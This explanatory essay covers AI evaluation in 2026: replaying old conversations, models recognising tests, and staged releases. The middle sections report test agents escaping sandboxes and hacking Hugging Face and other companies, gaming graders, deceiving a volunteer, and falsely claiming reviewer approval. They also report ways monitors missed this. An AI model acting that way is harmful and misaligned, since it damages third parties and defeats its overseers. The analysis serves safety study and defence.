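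A developer therefore needs to know how often a model recognises tests and how that changes its behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

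Replayed conversations mostly avoid the problem of models recognizing tests, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any thoughts about how people oversee or grade it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

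| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

Ordinary tests often have an obvious format, such as an exam question or a request for a file named "solution.py". When the copy mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

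The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one scenario, where the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In many of the other scenarios, the model never mentioned a test. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

The replayed conversations in the table also had an advantage, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might notice the difference. GPT-5.4 showed no sign of this when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations. It mentioned being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

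Replay can't replace staged tests for dangerous situations that seldom arise in ordinary conversations, such as a chance to escape human control. But models easily recognise many staged tests. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

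### What old conversations leave out

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would appear 12,500 times a day among 2.5 billion daily messages, so OpenAI still uses red-teaming and targeted tests for rare dangers.

Old conversations also lack the new uses that people will find for the model, and the mix of requests changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. They concluded that testers should probably use the most recent conversations available. However, OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

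The replayed conversations leave out many customers. For privacy reasons, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details first. The main study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, users of the coding agent and companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, it left out conversations with attached files. Someone who asks about a medical scan or a legal contract may well attach a file or choose a temporary chat, so the forecasts may be least reliable for some of the most sensitive uses.

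Harm that builds up over many replies is also hard to find this way. A replayed conversation may be long, but the older model wrote every answer in it except the last. If the new model would gradually draw a user into a delusion over three weeks, the replay captures only one of its replies. Long tasks for agents raise a similar problem, because a series of permissible actions can add up to a harmful result. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and concluded that tests should match real work in length as well as in the mix of tasks.

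The graders catch some faults by reading the model's private reasoning, for example when the model writes that a fact is invented and then gives it to the user anyway. This works only while models write down what they are doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

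### A version that outsiders can repeat

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders cannot check the company's forecasts directly. But they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave users free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. On average, the estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the one with the lower estimated rate did misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, while guessing would be right in 50%. This is better than might be expected from such old and simple conversations. About two thirds of those sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain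 only a greeting.

Replaying public chats from much older models also revealed a fault in GPT-5.1. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the model's calculator hacking appeared about as often in replays of WildChat as in real use. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, so they repeated the grading without it. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on how sure the model was, roughly tripled.

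Outsiders can use the same chats to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

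A model's behaviour in everyday chats may reflect a general tendency that also shows up when the stakes are high. But both methods may be measuring ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

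WildChat is a poor guide to agents. Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of fault most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. Better material is beginning to appear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection. In about 2% of sessions the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved its work. To replay such sessions with an unreleased model, outsiders would also need the code and tools as they were at the time, or a convincing imitation.

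## Safety tests that harmed outside systems in 2026

Testing an AI agent can cause damage if the agent can reach live systems. The risk is greatest in tests of hacking skill, where testers instruct the agent to attack something. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

In the largest of these incidents, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. Copies of a research model not intended for release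 did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the agents already had their flags by then, but believed that the grader would also check how they had got the flags. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

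### Why the tests ran without safeguards

Companies release their models with classifiers, programs that block prohibited activity such as writing malicious software. A low test score with the classifiers on may mean that the model lacks skill or only that a classifier stopped it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore switch the classifiers off to measure what the model itself can do, and use the result to decide how strong the safeguards on the public version must be. The UK's AI Security Institute also gave agents open internet access in the tests described in its *Incident Report*, because a human attacker would have it.

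This is a good reason to switch off classifiers, but OpenAI's tests also ran without the system prompts and automatic reviews that it uses in its products, and without the monitors that read models' written reasoning. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic relied mainly on the test environment being cut off from the internet, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

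Hacking tests also encourage the behaviour that makes them dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that such tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Impossible tasks add to the pressure to find a way around obstacles. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that some tasks had no valid solution, which the test's developers had not intended.

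Two of Anthropic's incidents also began when a model could not reach its intended target, and another followed a model's failed attempts to abort its task. At AISI, faulty instructions sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. Training may be another part, since OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing and exploiting their surroundings during a training run that contributed to its research model.

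### The warnings at OpenAI

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised without permission. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call responders decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and allowed hacking tests to resume on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

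The people who repaired the service were dealing with a security fault, and those leading the response did not understand why the messages between agents mattered. Another team had seen part of the same problem in May. Each sign was probably easier to dismiss at the time than it seems now, but the decision of 27 June is hard to defend because the responders had already connected the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network. Pausing an internal test for a few days would have delayed some results, but no one would have lost access to a product.

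OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring after learning what happened.

### Who discovered the harm

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nearly eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents using the message board.

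| Tester | Harmful activity in 2026 | Tester's discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | An alert about its own network |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | 24 July | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Records missed in July, found while preparing files for an outside review |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving its systems |

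Anthropic first described its incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. It attacked a real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

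Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had run. Its July search covered 141,006 runs, six of which belonged to the three incidents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

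In May, during another test run by Irregular, Google's Gemini model guessed login details for three websites that it misidentified as part of the exercise, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini apparently retrieved no data, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises Google for keeping the incident quiet for months. By late August, Meta had said that its models had also hacked real systems in tests before release.

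This problem may not affect every tester. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking outside systems.

### How the Claude models misjudged their situation

In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In July it described the first three as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. It argued that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones.

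In its alignment assessment of September 2026, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The company now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

A model could reasonably start by trusting the prompt. Suppose it was 99% sure that its surroundings were simulated, and then encountered seven independent signs that were each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together they would multiply the odds of reality by 2⁷, or 128, from 1:99 to 128:99, making reality more likely than simulation. But if the model assumes that an elaborate simulation would contain every such sign too, each sign multiplies the odds by 1, and no amount of evidence will change its conclusion.

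Mythos 5 reasoned in a similar way. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, the model assumed the scanners were scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic later showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

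The model also didn't need to be sure that the targets were real before stopping, because even a 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers is too great a risk to take to solve an exercise. In one replay, Anthropic asked the model for the probability that the targets were real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less instead of stopping.

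Further replays suggest that the false belief was not the main cause. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, much as before. Telling the model plainly that it was connected to a live system on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

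The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task's scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. The replays all began partway through the incident, so the results may partly reflect the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. AI graders judged many of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand.

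The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica, and stopped after discovering the mistake. In July Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign about newer models, but in most replays the model kept attacking. Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

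Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. In a new simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always correctly stated that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure does not show how often they would attack a real system. Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, but in the real incidents, the mistaken belief that they were in a test helped models justify behaving worse.

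### The limits of the outside investigations

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at its offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself or the company's own investigation. The findings therefore explain much about the agents but little about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

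OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI to go further by releasing the details of the hack for others to study and providing $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

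Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October METR's researchers received the same kind of access to internal systems as employees. This should let them examine the company's decisions as well as its models' behaviour, but Anthropic still chose its investigator and negotiated the terms.

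### What the testers changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as one of these, the responders would have needed to show that it was false to let the test continue. OpenAI is also isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

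Anthropic paused its hacking tests and resumed them with a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. It asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the environment is set up wrongly. AISI is restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

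Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that review models' reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI relies heavily on reading models' reasoning, so it could have the same problem if a future model deceives itself as Mythos 5 apparently did.

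### Whether this was testing at work

Irregular defended the tests in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, arguing that the problems they uncovered show the need for rigorous testing. AISI likewise considers this the kind of behaviour it exists to find before more capable models are widely available.

AISI's own incident best supports that view. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI shut the tests down within about an hour of the alert, found no resulting harm and published an account a week later. But the activity had begun three days before the alert, and the main attempt failed because the volunteer was careful.

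The argument fits the companies' incidents less well. OpenAI learned that its safeguards were inadequate only after its agents had broken into another company, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when it discovered what they had done in tests. These tests measured hacking skill, so a model could score well while behaving badly. The tests produced evidence of a fault, but the companies found it late because they were not looking for it.

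Others argue that running a powerful model inside a company is already a form of deployment and needs the same caution as a public release. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that internal use is a form of deployment. No launch review would have prevented it, because OpenAI never intended to launch the model that did most of the damage. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, with fewer protections than customers' versions have. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, just as ChatGPT's users had not agreed to test a flattering update. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts thought the incident showed OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability.

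Testers cannot apply "the same caution" by keeping all the same safeguards, because they have to switch off classifiers to find out what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. They can still isolate the environment, set clear limits and watch each run as it happens. These precautions would seldom spoil the measurement, since an agent that steals an answer from another company has not shown that it can solve the exercise. Internet access is a harder choice, because each restriction makes AISI's tests less realistic, but its earlier open access put people at risk who had nothing to do with the test.

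## Releasing a model in stages, or holding it back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

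OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and automated abuse on social media. GPT-2 wrote more coherently than earlier models, and OpenAI expected fake content to become cheaper to produce. The model was still crude by today's standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on well-known topics it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes the delay in releasing GPT-2 as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

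### What OpenAI learned in nine months

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI staff used the intervals between GPT-2 releases to monitor websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse the model, probably because of the news coverage in February, but nobody sharing working code for it. Most of the people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning.

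OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to larger versions, after long negotiations over legal terms. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and got it to produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
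|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full model's text was only a little more credible than that of the version released before it, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The company had also trained a program that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but did not consider the program accurate enough to use alone.

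In August OpenAI had said that a finding by one of its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might stop the last stage of the release. Middlebury's finding about propaganda was worrying but did not stop it. By November other organisations had released larger language models, and a group of students had published a close imitation of GPT-2, so withholding the original would have protected few people. OpenAI kept to its timetable partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

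OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but that does not show that the delay prevented any, because the fears may have been exaggerated. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that a search of public forums can miss governments and skilled criminals, who were best able to misuse the model.

### From larger models to wider access

Once OpenAI published GPT-2's weights (its parameters), it could never recall the model. The 1.5 billion weights take up about six gigabytes at four bytes each, so they fit on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the file can copy it or train it further, as the Middlebury researchers did.

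The leading American companies now keep their best models on their own servers, and "staged release" usually means gradually letting more people use the same model. Each request passes through the company's computers, so the company can record it, block it, suspend the account or replace the model. Waymo's expansion from city to city follows the same principle. But a company loses this control if someone steals or leaks the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its servers before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days.

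The change also affected what developers can learn from each stage. With GPT-2, OpenAI had to guess from a small model how a larger one would behave. A company that widens access observes the model it intends to release, but has to guess from the first users how later ones will use it. If the first users are security engineers at a bank, for example, the company will learn little about how the model treats a lonely teenager.

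The first users may also hesitate to criticise a company that can withdraw their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets a model early.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to the general public because the model's abilities had increased so much. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic expanded the programme in early June to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

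The restriction gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had a similar tool, and it gave Anthropic time to build filters against misuse. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, the company said it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. This plan resembles OpenAI's use of smaller models in 2019. Willison thought that giving trusted teams a head start justified the wait.

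General release required stronger protection against hacking, and Anthropic itself judged when it had met this condition. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this took less than three months. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Glasswing's members got Mythos 5, for which Anthropic planned to lift some of these safeguards.

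Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this and a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article finds that the government's actions amount to one in practice.

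Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to begin with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it hoped to learn from the preview, which began on 26 June, whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. A preview with trusted partners is better suited to the second question. Security engineers will soon notice if a filter blocks their ordinary work, but they are unlikely to attack the filter as a criminal would. To find weaknesses that criminals might exploit, OpenAI relied more on red-teaming, including over 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching for jailbreaks (prompts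 that defeat a model's safeguards) that work in many situations.

OpenAI had a process for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks, and it expected to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone within weeks. It had also judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability, because the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The preview could not show how Sol would behave with its safeguards off. They were off two weeks later, when Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests.

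In 30 days of early access, government testers could measure a model's hacking skill and warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but they could not observe harms that take months to develop. It is also unclear which test results would lead officials to object. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details in early November.

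### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Dario Amodei helped to write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and is now Anthropic's chief executive. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI companies need to slow down, though not stop. Anthropic had adopted three delays of its own:

| Measure | What the interval allows | What extends or ends it |
|---|---|---|
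| A delay of at least six weeks, to January, before pretraining the next model | Better alignment, and better protection of the weights against theft | Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory |
| A pause in the general release of new frontier models | Better filters against misuse | Anthropic will end it when the filters reach its standard |
| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on capabilities | Tests of the model before it can influence its successor | It ends after 14 days, but Anthropic may lengthen it for later models |

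Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei stressed that no safety incident had prompted the delay. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Many of those issues may have been trivial, so the number does not show how much safer the company became.

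The release pause is most like a stage in a staged release, because Anthropic measured its filters, found them inadequate and stopped. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. The 14-day wait is weaker because it ends on a set date rather than when a model passes a test. Anthropic could still hold the model back if testers found something alarming in those two weeks, but the wait doesn't require it to.

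A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause delayed much, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend those weeks on later phases of training anyway. Another replied that such a public claim, if false, would probably prompt a whistle-blower to come forward.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic will presumably start training in January with better methods than it had in November and recover most of the lost time.

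The shorter wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. If Anthropic maintains this wait while AI increasingly speeds up its own development, the group expects a delay of about two weeks in the full automation of AI research and about four weeks in the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Amodei recommends a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates this would delay the same milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively, assuming the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Lifland warns that all these estimates are medians of wide ranges.

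The estimate of 2 to 3 days is a good reason not to count the training delay as a slowdown of AI. But Anthropic mainly wanted the time for security and alignment. If the six weeks prevented a theft of the weights, the delay would have been worthwhile even without postponing dangerous capabilities at all.

### The case for learning by release

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems early and using what happens to improve the next ones. The first argument for it is that private testing misses some of the ways people will use a system. In 2019 OpenAI listed propaganda and spam among the misuses it feared, but not people growing attached to a chatbot or confiding suicidal thoughts to it. Release also reveals benefits. Within months of GPT-2's first release, outsiders had used it to complete computer code, correct grammar and answer medical questions.

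Timing also matters, because mistakes usually do less harm while systems are weak. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan may cost someone their savings, but an agent with the same tendency could bankrupt a company whose accounts it runs. A developer that kept its models private for ten years would still have to release one eventually. That model would be far more powerful, and its users would have had no practice with weaker ones.

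Releasing a model also lets society adapt to it. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the staged release would give the public time to become a little more suspicious of what it reads. They describe a tool that raised untrained people's accuracy at recognising machine-written text from 54% to 72% by highlighting unexpected words. In another experiment, crowd workers did no better than chance, but students who had first gone through a few examples together did much better. Schools, courts and software makers also need some experience of a technology before they can write sensible rules for it.

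Releasing in stages keeps the price of these lessons down. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 replies, and the developer needs two days after the first case to notice the problem and stop it. In a small stage with 10,000 replies a day, the expected number of further cases during those two days is

2 × 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2.

If one in every 50,000 of a model's replies is harmful, a release that produces 100 million replies a day will produce about 2,000 harmful ones a day. The developer learns the same thing from the first case in a small release as in a large one, but far fewer people are hurt in the small release.

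### Hard to foresee, then hard to reverse

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty with this approach, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission worried about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, a problem people could tackle. Nobody could yet predict what cars would do to cities, and by the time the effects were clear, millions of people had arranged their lives around driving.

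When developers release a model in stages to learn about its effects, a small early stage may end before a slow effect appears, and a large one may make people dependent on the model before anyone has learned enough. For example, users' attachment to GPT-4o made the model hard for OpenAI to withdraw, even though it ran on the company's own servers.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and arrangements that people can correct easily, because he did not expect forecasts to improve enough. Staged release fits this advice well if the developer can still reverse it. To make that easier, the developer can withhold the weights, keep the previous version running and tell users how long a trial will last. A hospital that uses the model can help by keeping enough trained staff to manage without it.

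This reply is sound, but it requires companies to act against some of their own interests. A business that earns money from regular use has a reason to encourage the dependence that later makes withdrawing a model painful. Regulators could require the previous version to remain available or limit early contracts to a few months, but such rules would also discourage customers from investing in the new system.

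### Competition and shorter stages

A stage reveals a fault only if it lasts long enough. In the example above, the small stage produces 280,000 replies in four weeks, and the chance that none of them is harmful is 6%. If the developer cuts the stage to one week because a rival is about to launch, that chance rises to 50%. The developer can still announce a staged release, and customers will hardly notice the difference.

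Competition can also make a staged release pointless, as OpenAI found when others published models like GPT-2. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, which The Straits Times sees as a sign of commercial pressure.

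Amodei replies that good practices can also spread through competition. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in it. But Amodei concedes that being in the lead, which makes Anthropic's example more influential, speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, arguing that rivals copy Anthropic's racing as well as its precautions, and that those precautions are still far from adequate.

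It is also hard for one company to justify stopping alone. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, illustrates this with invented odds. If things go well 80% of the time when the careful company leads and 60% when somebody else does, the careful company makes matters worse by dropping out. This reasoning depends on the race continuing at the same speed without that company. It also depends on the company judging its own carefulness correctly, and every company in the race may believe that it is the careful one.

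A binding rule would avoid much of this problem, since no domestic rival could gain by skipping a stage. Amodei wants American law to impose waiting periods and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects bitter disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough, because nobody can yet measure this well. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is probably easier to check than a safety argument, but it would also slow harmless research.

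There is also some hope for voluntary delay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. At least two leading competitors accepted some delay within months of each other, although OpenAI did so only after an incident.

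### When the first serious failure may be the last

Developers can learn from a failure after release only if people survive it and can correct the system afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this will not be true of an AI much more capable than humans.

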